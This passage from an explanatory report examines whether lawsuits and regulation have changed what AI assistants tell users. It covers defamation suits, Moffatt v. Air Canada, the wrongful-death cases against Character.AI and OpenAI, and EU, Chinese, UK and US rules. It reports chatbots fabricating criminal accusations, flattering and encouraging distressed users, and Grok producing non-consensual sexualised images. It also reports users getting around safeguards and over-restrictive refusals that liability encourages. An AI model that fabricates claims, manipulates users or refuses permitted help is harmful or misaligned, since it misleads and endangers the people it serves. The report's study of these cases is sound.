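| Starbuck and Meta | Settled in August 2025 | No court examined whether the answers had changed |
| Starbuck and Google | Proceeding since July 2026 | He alleges new false statements until October 2025 |
| Keene and Google | Amended complaint in October 2026 | He alleges false statements until late September 2026 |
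| Munich publishers and Google | Order against Google in May 2026, with an appeal announced | Later summaries warned readers not to confuse the companies |

ChatGPT's answer about Holmen changed before any regulator had ruled. OpenAI said the false story came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports noyb's explanation that ChatGPT could now search the internet. A search for Holmen's name would find news about the false story, so the complaint's publicity may have helped correct it. The model might still tell the story without a search, and noyb continued with the complaint.

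Wolf River's case shows how a platform can fix one answer and miss another. Google said it acted quickly once it learned of the problem. But PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a search for Wolf River's name and the word "complaint" on 11 November 2025 still produced the false claim about the attorney general. One search can't show how many people saw the claim, though a customer checking the company's reputation might well type those words.

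Keene alleges that Google's false description of him came back after more than a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he complained to Google twice in late May 2025 and again after 27 June, and the company apologised privately for an unknown error. In his new complaint, he says that an overview again described him as serving a life sentence in June 2026, and that another mentioned a weapons conspiracy in September, although he says he was never charged with a weapons offence. He names people who he says saw the same or similar results, which is more than Starbuck has offered so far. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October, and no court has tested these allegations.

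Starbuck's claim against Meta ended faster than any of the others. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he sued after Meta's chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the Capitol attack. Meta settled within about four months, and Starbuck went on to advise it on AI bias, but few people seeking a correction have his following or his lawyers.

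The Munich case has the clearest evidence of a corrected answer. The court recorded that searches combining the publisher's name with the German word for "scam" had begun to produce different summaries, which told readers not to confuse the publisher with the disreputable company. These were realistic searches, since Google's autocomplete had suggested the phrase. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, so it is unclear whether the complaint prompted it.

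Google argued that the court no longer needed to act because the old text was gone. The court issued an order anyway, banning eight of the ten statements one publisher had complained about and seven of the other's nine. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. This gives it a reason to keep the old claims from returning, which an apology or an improved answer does not. But the order covers particular statements in particular summaries, so if Google's AI produces a different false accusation, the publishers may have to start again.

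## Do claims by harmed users change what assistants say?

Companies have announced safeguards within days or weeks of lawsuits over their assistants, but there is little evidence that the answers became safer as a result. The claimants relied on an assistant's answer, or talked to one at length, and say they or a relative were harmed. Unlike people who want a false statement about themselves corrected, they mostly ask for compensation, which a court can award without requiring changes to the assistant.

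### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare after flying, within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

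British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and cost Moffatt money.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It considered the chatbot part of the website, and Air Canada responsible for everything there. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but it could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the site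 against another.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

After the decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada, a business that puts a chatbot on its website will find it hard to disown what the chatbot tells customers, but the decision settles little else. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes it as a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot gave the bad answer 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been a stock reply rather than generated text.

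The reasoning may not apply to a general assistant either. Moffatt was buying a ticket from the company whose chatbot gave the advice, which made the duty of care easy to establish. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an airline's fares isn't dealing with the airline, and will have seen OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Similar warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim.

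The complaint may have done more to correct Air Canada's chatbot than the ruling did. In February 2023, a year before the decision, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal ordered a payment but did not require the airline to fix the chatbot. Shortly after the decision, the technology site Ars Technica could find no chatbot on Air Canada's website. If the airline had withdrawn it, customers lost its correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

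### The cases over self-harm and death

The most serious claims concern people who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent a lot of time on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, and had allegedly become dependent on one of them. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

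In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT, which their son had first used for schoolwork, became his confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued.

Other claimants have since sued over different harms, according to three Law360 reports. *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a couple allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive. *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* concerns a 13-year-old who used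 Gemini on a laptop from her school.

Most of these claimants rely on some combination of three legal theories. The details vary between American states, but each theory gives the company a reason to make a different kind of change.

| Theory | What the claimant broadly has to show | What the company might change |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, even if the company took care | The model, age checks, or what happens when a user is in danger |
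| Failure to warn | The company should have warned of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the harm | The warning, which can leave the answers as they were |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and did not meet it | Testing, monitoring and release decisions |

All three also require proof that the fault helped cause the harm. OpenAI disputed that link in its November 2025 response to the Raines. It said that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms, and that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyers replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

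When the person harmed never used the assistant, companies also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response to a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have stopped him.

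### Whether an answer is a product or speech

Character.AI's defence in the Garcia case raised two questions that could end many such claims before trial. One is whether generated text counts as speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects. The other is whether an assistant is a product, since product liability law traditionally covers physical goods, not ideas. If the text is protected speech or the assistant is not a product, a claimant may have no case, however dangerous the answer was.

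Character.AI compared Garcia's lawsuit with failed claims that an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons had led to suicides. Its lawyers argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate the public's right to receive speech, according to Courthouse News. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that relying on the audience's rights is appealing because the court need not decide whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. It also notes that a California judge held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products.

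On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", and said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

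At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reports that Conway had rejected the free speech defence "at least for now".

The legal scholar Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the judge was plainly wrong about speech. In his view, words strung together are speech by definition, and the only question is who is speaking. FIRE, an American free speech group, answers in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train and fine-tune a model, and that the model's output conveys those choices. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, disagreed, arguing that generated text lacks human intent because a statistical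 process produces it.

FIRE's argument is more convincing for answers that a company deliberately shapes, such as a refusal written to match its published rules, than for answers the company never wanted and says it tried to prevent. Even if all generated text counts as speech, companies would not be immune, since defamation law already imposes liability for some speech.

Goldman also objects to Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with the app without discussing what it says. Age checks and reporting tools are fairly easy to separate from the text, but a model's tendency to agree with a distressed user shows up only in the text. If other courts make the same distinction, companies will have a stronger legal reason to control who uses an assistant than to improve what it tells users.

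Conway also allowed claims against Google, partly because the company had allegedly helped build the model and supplied cloud services. Goldman worries that anyone who supplies a model to another company could become liable for whatever that company builds. Suppliers might respond by checking their customers more carefully or by refusing to let others adapt their models.

### Settlements and unfinished cases

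The Garcia case never reached a trial or an appeal that could have tested Conway's reasoning. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026, Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants had settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In April it gave them more time, according to a June order in *Demonstrably Untrue Claim Ends Google Teen Harm Fee Bid* (2026).

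A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a judgment, but it does not establish whether the product was defective. The parties announced the agreement without disclosing its terms, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had promised to change anything.

The Raines' case has moved slowly. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with other lawsuits against OpenAI so one court could handle shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. The cases then paused until the court assigned a trial judge. In August, a year after the Raines sued, that judge approved the lawyers who would lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge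 approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed against the company over two days in October. Four private claimants sued in San Francisco over alleged harm from its products, and a mother brought a proposed class action over children's data. The attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed the rest. Florida had sued in June.

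The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public, especially parents, by presenting ChatGPT as safe. They cite dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and encouragement of delusions. They also describe some models' flattery as a way to manipulate users and make them dependent. A state can add up small harms to many people, which one family cannot do. But a company can respond to a deception claim by promising less, without improving the assistant.

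Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died, is one of the private claimants. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No court appears to have decided after a trial whether an assistant's answers caused a death.

### What companies changed, and when

No ruling requires a safeguard, so the main evidence that lawsuits changed these products is timing. Character.AI made several changes soon after families sued.

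| Date | Claim or court decision | Safeguard or outside test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces stricter limits for minors and a reminder after an hour's use, and says it had recently added a pop-up pointing to a crisis line |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Within days, the company announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
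| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims continue | |
| September 2025 | More families sue | Two child safety groups report 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing with accounts registered to children |
| October 2025 | | The company says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | The defendants agree to settle | |
| October 2026 | | The company files for bankruptcy |

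The announcements in late 2024 followed the lawsuits so closely that the company must have begun some of the work beforehand, since it probably could not have trained a separate model so quickly. The lawsuits may still have determined when it finished or announced the work.

The September test is evidence that serious faults remained after those changes. In it, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative had adults pose as children aged 13 to 15 and counted incidents such as sexual or manipulative messages. They had not run the same conversations before the safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether the app had become safer.

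Character.AI made the most drastic change when it decided to end open-ended chat for minors. The decision came eight weeks after that test, five months after Conway's ruling and during an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. The company cited questions from regulators among its reasons, but no one can say how much the lawsuits contributed. The change also restricted who could use the chat, and did not in itself improve the answers adults received.

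OpenAI's sequence is denser.

| Date | Claim or court decision | Safeguard or outside test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | | OpenAI says it is adding reminders to take breaks and working on better detection of distress |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| 2 September 2025 | | OpenAI announces parental controls and the routing of distressed users to other models, and says the work was already under way |
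| September 2025 | | The Center for Countering Digital Hate obtains harmful answers through a 13-year-old's account |
| 29 September 2025 | | Parental controls become available |
| Early October 2025 | | A *Washington Post* columnist gets around the controls within minutes by creating a new account |
| 3 October 2025 | | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits | |
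| May 2026 | | OpenAI describes safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next |

OpenAI had announced work on handling users' distress three weeks before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted all of that work. It is more likely to have prompted the parental controls, which OpenAI announced publicly only after the family sued and released within five weeks. But the death itself and the publicity around it might have prompted them even without a legal claim.

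The parental controls also cover fewer of the cases than the publicity suggests. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the claimants' breakdown of eight of the lawsuits. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involve minors. Parental controls could not have helped the users in the other six. The October model update applied to adults as well, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked the company's figures for its effect.

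Neither sequence includes a re-test with a comparison company. For example, researchers could have run the same long conversations in July and November 2025 on both ChatGPT and an assistant whose maker faced no such lawsuit.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, European claimants will find it easier to argue that an assistant is a product, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write its rules into national law by that date, and the rules cover products put on the market afterwards. They can also cover an assistant launched earlier if a later update changes it substantially.

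Liability under the directive is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property and data used only for work. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

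Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves to support a claim. Moffatt could not have recovered an air fare this way, and a person whom an assistant falsely calls a criminal would also have to rely on another law.

The rules on evidence may matter most for assistants, because the company holds the test results and records of earlier complaints. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

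Suppose a man stops taking a medicine on an assistant's advice and has a seizure. He may be able to produce the conversation and his medical records, but not explain why the model gave the advice. Under the new rules, a court could order the company to disclose how often the model had failed similar questions in testing. If the company withheld the results, it would have to prove that the assistant was safe.

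It is unclear, though, whether bad advice alone counts as a defect. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's highest court held that inaccurate advice did not make a printed newspaper defective. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A company could argue that an assistant's answer is like the newspaper column. A claimant could reply that a person wrote the column and the newspaper only carried it, whereas the software itself generates the answer, which is its purpose. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided the question.

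### Whether liability makes companies more careful

In theory, liability works by making a company pay for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay C$1 million for a fault should be willing to spend up to that amount to prevent it. Legal risk can also counter a company's incentive to keep users engaged, because a flattering answer that brings a user back may also count against the company with a jury.

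Individual claims do little to change what assistants say when few people bring them. In a hypothetical example, an airline's chatbot leads 1,000 customers to overpay by C$650 each, and ten of them bring claims like Moffatt's. At C$812 per claim, the airline pays C$8,120 and keeps C$643,500 from the other 990 customers. It would lose money by fixing the chatbot. Someone who gets a misleading answer about the news has even less chance of proving a loss worth claiming. Individual lawsuits are therefore best suited to serious, well-documented harms, which only a tiny share of bad answers cause.

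Delay weakens the incentive further. Garcia waited almost 15 months for a settlement, and the Raines had waited longer than that by December 2026 without a trial. Tech Justice Law, which represents claimants, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model before the Raines sued. A judgment could still affect how the company builds later models, but it would come too late to correct GPT-4o.

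A company may also run out of money before it pays. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. This suggests lawsuits can be costly enough to get a company's attention. But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed its failure on high development costs and owed more than $50 million. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with new claims may recover little.

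Liability may instead make assistants too cautious. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, if the threat of lawsuits raises the penalty for a wrong answer from three points to 19, the chance of being right needed to justify an answer rises from 75% to 95%. That higher threshold is sensible if a mistake does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But a company can be sued over a harmful answer and is rarely sued over an unhelpful refusal, so it has reason to set the threshold higher than users would want.

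There is some evidence that safety restrictions also affect users who don't need them. Altman wrote on X in October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, which made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. He did not attribute the restrictions to lawsuits, and OpenAI planned to relax them. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors stopped harmless conversations along with dangerous ones.

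Courts could reduce over-caution by asking whether a company took reasonable steps to make its answers safe and by giving it no credit for refusals that left a person in danger without help. Claimants could also help by settling only if the company agrees to a published outside test of the promised changes that counts needless refusals.

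## What can regulators make platforms do, and has it changed answers?

Regulators can require complaint channels, outside audits, incident reports and changes to an assistant, but few of their rules set a standard for ordinary answers. Most of the rules cover illegal content, people in crisis or catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Even so, Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 and several governments' action over Grok's sexualised images in 2026 both led to product changes within weeks. The changes in Italy did little to improve ChatGPT's accuracy. Grok's public replies improved, but it still made sexualised images of people outside those replies.

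### Complaint channels

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people detailed rights to complain, but legislators designed them for content that users post. A service that stores such content must let anyone report illegal material electronically, and it must confirm that the report arrived and explain its decision. A social network must also give users at least six months to appeal, free of charge, and can't leave appeals to software alone. Users who still disagree can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding.

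These rights suit a public Grok reply on X or a shared ChatGPT conversation, but not a wrong answer in a private chat, which nobody has posted and which is usually legal. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules. That status requires audits and risk assessments but gives users no right to appeal an answer.

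China's rules address generated answers more directly. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company that offers an assistant to the public must provide an easy way to complain, publish its procedure and response times, and tell people the result. A company that finds unlawful output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. A draft gave companies three months to retrain their models, but the final version set no deadline.

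The Chinese measures also require companies to make answers more accurate and reliable. But answers must uphold "core socialist values", so a true statement can be unlawful. This may help explain why Chinese chatbots refused to answer so many of NewsGuard's questions, since a company that must correct forbidden answers has a reason to avoid subjects that could produce them.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to provide easy ways to report illegal content and to act on complaints. In *Grok'd*, published in January 2026, the investigative non-profit CIR interpreted the Act as applying to images from the assistant Grok on X, but not to the same images on Grok's own website. In February the British government promised to close this gap by applying the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would still not cover answers that are wrong but legal, such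 as an incorrect tax deadline.

### Audits

Under the DSA, the largest platforms and search engines must assess each year how their services could contribute to large-scale harm, for example to elections, public health or children. They must then reduce those risks and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their duties. If the auditor finds a failing, the company has a month to say how it will address it or to justify doing nothing. The audits mainly examine governance, so an auditor could approve a company's procedures without asking its assistant the kinds of questions journalists use in product audits.

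ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the duties that come with its designation under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). How much of ChatGPT these duties cover is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the decision rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, well above the threshold of 45 million, but many answers involve no search. An answer about a drug dose is clearly covered if ChatGPT looks it up, but if the model answers without searching, the Commission may have to argue that chat is a "related system" of the search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for that.

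In the United States, the new audit laws mostly address catastrophic risk. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires developers of the most advanced models to commission annual independent audits and to publish plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A company could therefore do well in such an audit even if its assistant regularly gets election dates wrong.

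California and Virginia have started with rules for auditors. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards, and Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. California's AB 1405 sets up a public register and, according to the Transparency Coalition, bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. That could keep out unqualified firms, but lawmakers would need to define "audit" carefully to avoid applying the ban to a newsroom or university that tests chatbots without the company's involvement.

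The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Their promise carries out a September 2026 White House accord. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the standards require.

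### Incident reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission. These include deaths, serious damage to health and major disruption of infrastructure. An answer about medicine that led to a death could qualify, but thousands of smaller mistakes would not. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these even more narrowly, as events such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury.

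Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number will be hard to interpret because it leaves out people in danger who were not referred. A company that reports 1,000 referrals might have missed 50 such people or 5,000. A useful report would also estimate the missed cases from a sample of conversations.

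American officials have asked for reports about more ordinary failures, but no law requires them. In November 2025, former federal officials writing for Georgetown Law proposed that companies keep a public log of incidents, respond to the most dangerous answers within 24 hours, and notify users who had received harmful flattery. They also wanted companies to test whether people could easily submit complaints and to publish summaries of those complaints.

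A month later, dozens of state attorneys general sent similar demands to leading AI companies in a letter about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to publishing response times, warning affected users, and undergoing outside audits that the auditors could publish without company approval. The letter addressed the quality of everyday conversations, which most of the audit laws do not, but a company could ignore it unless a state was prepared to sue. Several states have since sued OpenAI, partly over flattery.

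The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to answer its questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an inquiry doesn't itself order changes, although Character.AI cited questions from regulators when it ended open-ended chat for minors.

### Access for researchers

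The DSA can also help outsiders find faults that companies have not reported. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two routes. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study large-scale risks and whether the company's remedies work. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data publicly accessible on the service.

Public data is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. Researchers will still need test accounts to find out what ChatGPT tells people. Internal data could be more useful, particularly the dates of changes to filters and models. After its report, AlgorithmWatch found that Copilot was blocking far more election questions, but it had no record of these changes to show why.

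AlgorithmWatch is already using the data access granted to vetted researchers to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. The project does not address accuracy, but researchers could use the same access to examine how an assistant selects and ranks its sources. ChatGPT comes under these rules in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how much data OpenAI will hand over.

### Changes to the product

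Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the duties it can enforce concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, systemic risks. A model that often gets pension rules wrong wouldn't obviously break any of these duties.

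From 2 December 2026 the AI Act also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers both apps built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards. A general assistant with weak filters can therefore break the law even if its maker never intended this use. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as one example of an adequate safeguard.

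California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to change their AI's conversations as well as file reports. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for directing users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

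| Rule | What it requires | Answers it mainly concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, strictest tier | Risk assessments, audits and data access | Those that add to large-scale harm | Covers X and Google Search, and ChatGPT from January 2027 |
| AI Act, rules for models | Documentation, plus risk tests and incident reports for the most powerful models | Those linked to systemic or catastrophic risk | The Commission can enforce it |
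| AI Act, image ban | Safeguards against sexual images made without consent | Intimate images and child abuse material | In force since 2 December |
| China's interim measures | Complaint channels and correction of unlawful output | Everyday answers | In force since 2023 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Risk assessments, reporting tools and removal | Illegal content and content harmful to children | In force |
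| California SB 243 | Crisis procedure, reminders and yearly reports | Companion chatbots' conversations about self-harm or with minors | In force, with reports from July 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audits | Those linked to catastrophic risk | Enacted in 2026 |
| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | None specifically | Voluntary, with a deadline of 31 December |

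### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected to the use of personal data in training, the lack of age checks and the inaccuracy of some information ChatGPT gave about people, and it cited a recent data breach. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante published a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April after OpenAI had met enough of them.

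OpenAI published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data and gave Europeans a form to object to its use of their data in training. It asked Italian users to confirm their age. It also let people request the deletion of false information about them, but told the authority that correcting it was technically impossible at the time.

The Garante almost certainly caused these changes, because OpenAI made them in about four weeks, they matched the authority's conditions, and the service stayed offline until they were in place. The Garante had raised inaccuracy as a legal problem, but the changes it accepted mainly gave people more information and control over their data and left inaccuracy largely unsolved. A year later, OpenAI still said it could not correct Max Schrems's date of birth.

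In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, fined OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the regulator found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ruling also cancelled an order for OpenAI to run a media campaign about how it trains its models, as WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) notes.

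PPC Land (2026) reports that the court based its judgment almost entirely on a procedural point, that Italy had no authority to decide the case. The court did not find that OpenAI had obeyed the law. OpenAI had no base in the EU when the investigation began, but it later established one in Ireland, whose regulator normally takes the lead on companies based there, as with noyb's two complaints about false statements.

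Italy therefore got its results from a temporary loss of service, not the penalty. Blocking an assistant is a blunt way to change it, since every user in the country also loses the good answers. But in Italy it worked before the company had time to litigate.

### Governments and Grok's images

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "spicy mode" for adult images. By December, people on X were replying to strangers' photographs and asking Grok to undress the people in them. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 41% were sexualised images of women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. AI Forensics, which collected 20,000 of Grok's images, found that simple requests were enough to produce sexualised images.

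Officials in many countries acted within days of one another. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January 2026, and on 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal records about Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent.

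On 9 January, X limited image generation on the social network to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that anyone could still make images in the separate Grok app without paying. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Part of this restriction applied only in countries where such images are illegal, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

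That limit is a good sign that the law influenced X's decision, because the bad publicity was worldwide and would have been a reason to apply the restriction everywhere. It doesn't show which government mattered most. Several regulators, the press and the public were pressing X at once, so no country without that pressure is available for comparison.

Independent tests began almost immediately. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares Grok's public images on X before and after the first restrictions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how Reuters reporters tested the chatbot on photographs of themselves and one another. Months later, WIRED searched public links on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

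| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics, public images on X | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics, public images on X | Below 10% |
| 14–16 January | Reuters, 55 requests to the chatbot | 45 sexualised images |
| 27–28 January | Reuters, 43 requests to the chatbot | 29 sexualised images |
| June | WIRED, hundreds of public links on Grok's website | Dozens of sexualised images made without consent |

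The large fall in AI Forensics' figures came before or around X's announcement on 14 January. X may have added filters before it announced them, or the paywall may have driven away many of the people who wanted such images. Subscribers made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics thinks some safeguards were working on X, which seems likely given the size of the fall.

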